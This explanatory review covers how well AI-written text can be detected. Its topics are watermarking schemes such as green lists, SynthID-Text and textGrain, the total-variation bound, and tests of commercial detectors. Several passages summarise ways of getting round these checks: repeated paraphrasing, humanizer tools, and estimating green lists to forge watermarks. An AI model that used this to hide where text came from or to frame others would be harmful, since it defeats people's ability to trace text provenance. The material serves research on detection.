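Almost all the passages the detector missed were predictable. After "Barack", the model is nearly certain to write "Obama", so raising the scores of green words makes no difference. Computer code, set phrases and memorised text leave the model few choices, so they carry little signal. Short texts also carry little signal. If half the tokens are green where chance would give a quarter, a text needs 48 tokens to reach z = 4. If rewriting lowers the green share to 30%, it needs 1,200.

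### Watermarks after rewriting

The paraphrasing tests measured this kind of dilution. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, the heaviest DIPPER rewrite lowered the green-list watermark's detection rate on GPT-2 XL's passages from 100% to 57.2%. Of the other detectors compared, only the store of past outputs held up as well.

Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased 300-token passages that a watermarked OPT-13B had written as continuations of news articles. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate fell from 99.8% to 80.7% after one rewrite with DIPPER, below 50% after two and below 20% after five. A single rewrite with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a general chatbot, lowered the rate to 54.6%.

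Repeated rewriting lowers quality somewhat. Paid raters scored the DIPPER versions from 1 to 5, giving 70% of them a 4 or 5 for preserving the content and 89% a 4 or 5 for grammar and text quality. By the fifth round, the share for content had fallen to 61%. A question-answering model got 95.5% of its answers right from passages rewritten five times, compared with 97% from the originals, so the facts mostly survived. These ratings are for 2023 paraphrasers rewriting OPT's rather weak prose, and are little guide to how much quality would be lost with a current model.

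*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), by the inventors of the green-list watermark, argues that a paraphrase nearly always keeps some of the original phrases, so the watermark is weakened but still detectable in a longer text. After rewriting by GPT-3.5 or DIPPER, the watermark's AUROC was above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. When volunteers rewrote passages by hand to remove the watermark, detecting it took about 800 tokens on average at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

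The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still miss a large share of AI-generated texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Eight hundred tokens is about 560 words, which is a reasonable length for an essay but too long for a typical product review or forum post.

It is now less clear that longer texts are always easier to detect. *VOW* (2026) tested several watermarks against rewriting by a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and found it far more damaging than replacing 30% of the eligible words with synonyms. For one watermark, UPV, the detection rate after rewriting approached zero as the texts got longer.

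### Forged watermarks

The tiny false-positive rate holds only for writers who do not know the green lists. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked OPT-1.3B a million times and recorded which words tended to follow each of 181 common words. This let them estimate the green lists for those words, and a person could use the estimates to write text that the detector classified as the model's. The AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, meaning that the forgeries almost always scored higher than genuine watermarked text. The researchers worried that someone might falsely attribute offensive writing to an AI company.

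A watermark is harder to forge if each list depends on several previous tokens, because an attacker has far more lists to learn. But the watermark is also easier to erase. Suppose someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random. If each list depends on one earlier token, 56% of positions keep both their token and their list (0.75²). If it depends on four, only 24% do (0.75⁵). To reach the same z-score as before the changes, the text would need to be about three times as long in the first case and about 18 times as long in the second.

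### The watermarks in use

Google's SynthID-Text was the first watermark in a large public chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it replaces green lists with a tournament. The model draws a set of candidate tokens from its own probabilities, so likely words may appear several times. A secret key and the last four tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The tournament compares candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score from each pair, and repeats this with new scores until one token remains. The published experiments mostly used 30 rounds. To test a text, Google averages the scores of its tokens over all rounds. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

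When each match has two candidates, the tournament leaves each word's probability unchanged on average over the random scores, so the watermark need not harm the writing. Google tested this on about 20 million live Gemini answers, and users' thumbs-up rates with and without the watermark differed by 0.01%. Google then turned the watermark on for Gemini.

Independent measurements of SynthID-Text disagree widely. *BiMark* (2025), which proposes a rival watermark, includes these detection scores out of 100, before and after a mild DIPPER rewrite:

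| Length in tokens | SynthID-Text | SynthID-Text, rewritten | Green list | Green list, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.3 | 50.0 | 68.9 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 98.0 | 76.1 | 92.5 | 27.4 |
| 200 | 99.5 | 94.8 | 98.1 | 49.4 |
| 300 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 66.5 |

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, got far worse results from an open-source version of SynthID-Text. It detected only 6 of 30 watermarked texts before any rewriting. A small paraphrasing model then removed the watermark in 58 of 59 attempts, but these were all rewrites of the same six texts, so the sample is much smaller than it looks. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), far above what a properly set watermark test should produce. One likely cause is that it used the same cutoff for texts of every length, although short texts' scores vary more around 0.5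 by chance.

Their paper also cites a larger benchmark, WaterPark, in which SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8% to 49.8% under moderate paraphrasing. After one rewrite by ChatGPT, detection rates for all ten watermarks in that benchmark were below 30%. So SynthID-Text probably works well on unedited text of a few hundred tokens and survives light rewriting, but a thorough rewrite by a good chatbot removes it more often than not.

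OpenAI also announced a text watermark on 5 October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, but called the technology early and significantly limited. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make generated text identifiable by machine, and OpenAI planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU within weeks. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the system is called textGrain and that business customers using OpenAI's programming interface can opt in anywhere in the world.

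OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words are changed, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. In 2023, the green-list watermarking method caught 98% of passages of the same length at a false-positive rate about 300 times lower, though on a small, old model. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can make it more predictable still, which leaves less room for a watermark.

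A missing watermark is weak evidence of where a text came from. A person may have written it, editing may have removed the watermark, or the model may not add one. Nobody can enforce watermarking on open models that people run themselves.

### Humanizers and AI-polished human writing

Humanizers are commercial tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested one against Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, using 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each abstract. It was told to improve the original, once given only the abstract and once given the full article as well, and to write a new abstract from the article alone. Both detectors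 used a threshold of 0.5.

| Text | Pangram 3.2 flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Abstracts improved by AI, 2013–15 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Abstracts improved by AI, 2023–25 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts written by AI, both periods | about 97% | about 85% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5–3.4% | 3.9–4.0% |

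More than 96% of the AI versions passed both detectors after going through the humanizer. The tool made the abstracts about a quarter longer on average and less varied in vocabulary. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made sense or kept their meaning, so those that passed the detectors might not satisfy a reader.

That result also covers only one tool in one configuration. Jabarian and Imas found in a 2025 test that Pangram held up well against a different humanizer, and GPTZero's accuracy barely fell on the DIPPER paraphrases in RAID. But DIPPER is a research model for general paraphrasing, while a humanizer's makers can keep adjusting it until current detectors fail. Detector companies can retrain in response, so any figure for a detector and a humanizer applies only to the versions tested.

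It isn't obvious whether flags on AI-improved abstracts are mistakes. Karr and colleagues treat them as a risk of false accusation, because a researcher did the work and wrote the abstract, and AI only refined the language. By that reading, Pangram had a false-positive rate of 64% on the older abstracts. If the same texts count as AI-written, it correctly flagged 64% and missed 36%.

The details of the experiment support the second reading more than the paper's summary does. The summary describes the edits as light and compliant with typical guidelines, but Gemini's prompt was to improve the prose and make it sound more human-like, not only to correct grammar. Gemini may well have chosen most of the words in the result. Pangram flagged none of the 306 older originals, so it was detecting Gemini's contribution in the improved versions. Those flags are largely correct as judgements about who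 chose the words, and they do not belong in a false-positive rate, which concerns texts that people wrote.

The same flags can be badly wrong as evidence of misconduct, because many universities and journals allow AI help with language. A score above the threshold does not distinguish an abstract that AI polished from one it invented, since Pangram flagged most of both. Watermarks have the same limitation, because a chatbot that marks its output will also mark an essay it was only asked to tidy up. People writing in a second language have the most reason to ask for that kind of help. They may now face more risk of a false accusation from using a permitted tool to correct their English than from the English itself, which Pangram and Turnitin say their detectors handle fairly.

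Pangram flagged 26.6% of the original theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but 2.1% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues suggest that style explains the difference, since long and academic words were associated with higher scores. However, neither detector flagged any of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when scholars in those fields presumably used similar language. Undisclosed AI use is a simpler explanation, unless the detectors had been trained on the older abstracts. The number of false positives among the recent abstracts is unknown because there is no record of how they were written.

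## Must detection get worse? The 2023 bound and the tests of 2025 and 2026

Paraphrasers and humanizers defeat particular detectors, but a better detector might resist them. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any possible detector can perform, and predicted that the limit would tighten as language models improved. The proof is correct, but the prediction also depends on an assumption about how models improve, and the tests of 2025 and 2026 give that assumption little support.

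### The bound

Imagine a list of every possible text, with the probability that a person would write it and the probability that a model would. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For each text, take the difference between the two probabilities, ignore the sign, add up all the differences and halve the sum:

TV = ½ × Σ |p_AI(x) − p_human(x)|

TV is 0 if both sources produce each text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. It also equals the largest possible gap between the chance that an AI text belongs to a given collection of texts and the chance that a human text does. If TV is 0.2, that gap is at most 20 percentage points for any collection.

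A detector with a fixed threshold defines such a collection, namely all the texts it would flag. The chance that an AI text belongs to it is the detection rate (TPR), and the chance that a human text does is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The limit on AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, follows from this. At an FPR of zero, the detection rate can be at most TV. The ceiling then rises in step with the FPR until it reaches 1, at an FPR of 1 − TV, and stays there. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV²)/2 and the area under the flat part is TV, so

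AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

At a TV of 0.2, even the best possible detector would miss at least 79% of AI texts if it flagged 1% of human ones. Catching 90% at that false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. The bound gives only a maximum detection rate, and the best detector will often fall short of it. Sadasivan and colleagues construct a case in which that detector reaches the maximum at every false-positive rate, but in general it is guaranteed to do so at only one.

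### The premise about better models

The theorem holds for any two sources of text. The conclusion that detection must get worse also requires the assumption that more advanced models have a lower total variation distance (TV) from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues state this as an assumption and say it is very hard to test, because nobody can estimate the probability of every possible text.

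They offer two small experiments in support. In one, they invented an artificial language of three-token sequences, so they could calculate TV exactly, and trained small neural networks on 20,000 examples. Larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the other, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. They divided the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group and compared how often each sequence of groups occurred. The estimated TV fell as the models grew, at every sequence length they tried.

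Neither experiment is strong evidence about chatbots. Reducing a vocabulary to five groups discards most of the information about wording that a detector would use, so the true TV could be much higher than the estimate. Also, the models in both experiments had learned only to imitate the kind of text the researchers compared them with, and larger models imitate better. A chatbot gets further training to be a helpful assistant, which could make its writing less like human writing.

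The inventors of the green-list watermark raised a different objection. A computer's "random" choices come from a formula and a starting number, called a seed. A model can therefore produce only a limited set of texts, and a person is extremely unlikely to write one of them exactly. Strictly speaking, TV is then almost 1 and the bound rules nothing out. Sadasivan and colleagues accept this but reply that no practical detector could exploit it without knowing the seed. They prove a second version of the bound for detectors that run in a reasonable time, and it differs negligibly from the first. Watermarking avoids the limit because it is designed to raise TV, though paraphrasing can lower TV again.

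### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that detection remains possible at any TV above zero, provided the detector sees enough texts from the same source. Similarly, a coin's slight bias becomes clear only after many tosses. If the texts are independent, the TV between a batch of AI texts and a batch of human texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², so halving the TV roughly quadruples the number. With a TV of 0.1, the AUROC can't exceed about 0.6 for a single text but can come close to 1 for a large enough batch.

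This helps a social network that suspects an account of being a bot, because it can examine hundreds of posts. But Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the account's owner may write or edit some of them, in which case the posts don't all come from one source.

The result is much less useful to a teacher with one essay, because the essay's sentences and words depend on one another and can't be treated as separate samples. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that a document's token count is not a count of independent samples. A longer essay may still contain more evidence. Schnell notes that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that errors need not shrink to zero as the text grows.

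### Varied writers

In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) argues that false positives are unavoidable even if models stop improving. The 2023 bound compares AI text with a single distribution of human writing, but a teacher has many students who each write differently, and usually doesn't know how any one of them writes.

Suppose that for a share π of students, the TV between their own writing and the AI's is at most δ. By the inequality above, a detector that catches a share β of AI essays must flag those students' honest essays at a rate of at least β − δ. Averaged over all students, this gives

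FPR ≥ π × (β − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students have writing within a TV distance of 0.05 of the AI's, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The false-positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%. At that rate, if 10,000 students each hand in one honest essay, about 750 will be falsely accused. Nobody has measured the real values, and Garland stresses that the inputs are illustrative, chosen to give error rates roughly the size of those in earlier studies.

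A stricter policy makes the trade-off worse. If a university requires a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student, and the student whose writing is closest to the AI's is at a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

The algebra is sound, but how many students write this much like an AI is an empirical question. Garland thinks 5–20% is plausible at diverse universities, partly because seven detectors wrongly flagged most of the TOEFL essays in the 2023 study. That result does not rule out a detector that could tell those essays from AI text, and Garland warns elsewhere in the paper that a classifier's failure does not prove that TV is small.

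The inequality can also be used to estimate, from a detector's measured error rates, how many students could write like the AI. If a detector catches 95% of AI essays and flags 0.5% of honest ones, at most about 0.6% of the students can be writing within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the AI. Low measured error rates would rule out Garland's example for the population tested, but not necessarily for other groups.

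### Commercial detectors in 2025

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. They had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage, then tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text.

Their headline results use thresholds that they tuned separately for each kind of writing on the test passages themselves. A user could not do this in advance. Pangram's tuned threshold, for example, was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. The results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 are a better guide:

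| Detector | Human text flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The RoBERTa classifier caught nearly all the AI text only because it flagged nearly everything. GPTZero missed less AI text than Pangram for three of the four models, but it flagged about 14 human passages, while Pangram flagged none. With tuned thresholds, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of the AI text in every genre. Most of its misses at 0.5 therefore came from a badly chosen threshold rather than from any deep similarity between AI and human writing.

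Very short texts were harder. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's reached 3.3%.

### Commercial detectors in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar test on the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 well-known authors and divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI text under two conditions. In the style-imitation condition, each model read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style. In the plain condition, it wrote on the same topic from a prompt of a few words.

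| Result | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero (May 2026 model) | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain AI text missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Style-imitating AI text missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Style-imitating scientific text missed | 25 of 99 (25%) | 24 of 99 (24%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

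Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were in fiction, where it flagged about one human passage in ten. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a passage "Mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI, and Epoch AI counted this as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower their miss rates on imitations to 6% and 9%, respectively.

Finding no false positives in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%. The uncertainty is larger than that because each author contributed five passages. If a detector always gave the same verdict on passages by the same author, the test would amount to only 99 independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as 3%. The passages had also been public for years, so the detector companies may have used some of them as human examples in training.

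### Texts from before ChatGPT

Old archives allow larger tests of false positives, since hardly anyone could have written the texts with a chatbot. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications, each with five essays, to an American master's program in public policy. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT's release, GPTZero flagged virtually no essays as AI-written. By 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that it flagged.

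These essays are closer to coursework than Epoch AI's passages by established authors, and many of the applicants were not native speakers of English. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This matters because the earlier reassurance about commercial detectors and non-native writers came from the companies themselves. In the 2025 figures, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Greater use of AI is a likelier explanation for that gap than bias, given the results from the older essays.

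The researchers counted only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts of "AI written." An institution that also acted on weaker verdicts should expect more false positives.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a messier kind of text, 5.1 million ordinary web pages saved between 2019 and 2026, using Binoculars and an open Pangram model that is separate from the commercial product. The open model had fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. For the years before chatbots, it flagged a substantially higher share of pages than the study estimated to be AI-generated after correcting for detector errors. Even the corrected estimates for 2019 range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected a site was. Some of those pages may contain older machine-made text, such as automatic translations, and others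 may be false positives that the correction missed.

### Why chatbots have remained detectable

TPR can exceed FPR by at most TV, so the difference between the two rates measured in these tests also estimates a lower bound on TV. On plain AI text in Epoch AI's test, Pangram's TPR exceeded its FPR by 100 percentage points. Even if its true miss rate were 1% and its true false-positive rate 3%, TV would be at least 0.96. At that level the theorem allows almost perfect detection, so it places no serious limit on detectors of plainly prompted chatbot text.

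For style imitation, Pangram's results imply that TV is at least about 0.90 overall and 0.75 for scientific writing. It may be higher, because a better detector or a lower threshold might catch some of the texts that Pangram missed. The drop is still consistent with imitation bringing AI text closer to human writing. The imitation used only five sample passages and a prompt. Training a model on one person's work might bring the text even closer, and Sadasivan and colleagues had named such training as a way to evade detection.

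The premise that better models write more like people seems to fail for chatbots because of how companies train them. A base model learns only to continue existing text, most of which people wrote. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that raters prefer. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the base and assistant versions of the same models the openings of human-written texts and compared continuations of similar length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistant versions' continuations and 9.2% of the base versions'.

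So most of what Pangram detects appears to come from the assistant training. A more capable chatbot can remain easy to detect as long as its developers train it towards a recognizable style, but they may not keep doing so. Pangram may also have seen few base-model texts in training, and a detector built for them might do better, so the 9.2% doesn't prove that base models write almost exactly like people.

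### Newer models and disputed flags

Whether newer models are harder to detect depends partly on whether anyone updates the detector. OpenAI's 2019 detector, which nobody updated, caught far fewer of GPT-4's texts than of GPT-2's. Commercial detectors show no such decline between 2025 and 2026. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram missed 1.3–2.7% of each model's texts in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test and none of the plain AI text in Epoch AI's test a year later. Originality.ai's miss rate fell from 3–37% to 0.3%. These results don't establish that detection improved, because the 2025 texts were probably harder to recognize than Epoch AI's. They included short reviews, and the prompt asked the models to follow the content and structure of a human passage.

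No model was clearly the hardest to detect, either. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 20% of the imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5% of those by each of the other two models, while Originality.ai missed 27% of GPT-5.5's and 14% of Gemini's. If one model had come much closer to human writing than the others, all the detectors should have missed its texts most often, so these differences probably reflect weaknesses in particular detectors. Human and AI writing are more likely to overlap in scientific writing, where all three detectors missed the most text and conventions leave authors less room for a personal style.

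A low average error rate cannot settle a dispute about one text. Schnell shows that one could be certain an AI wrote a particular essay only if no person could have written it, which is hardly ever true of ordinary prose. Human readers are not a reliable check either. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays, about half of which GPTZero had flagged. Of the essays the officers thought more likely human, GPTZero had classed about 30% as AI-written, and of those they thought more likely AI-written, it had classed about 32% as human. The researchers treated GPTZero's verdicts as correct, which is reasonable on average because it rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT. But nobody recorded how the applicants wrote the disputed essays, so the officer may have been right about any one of them.
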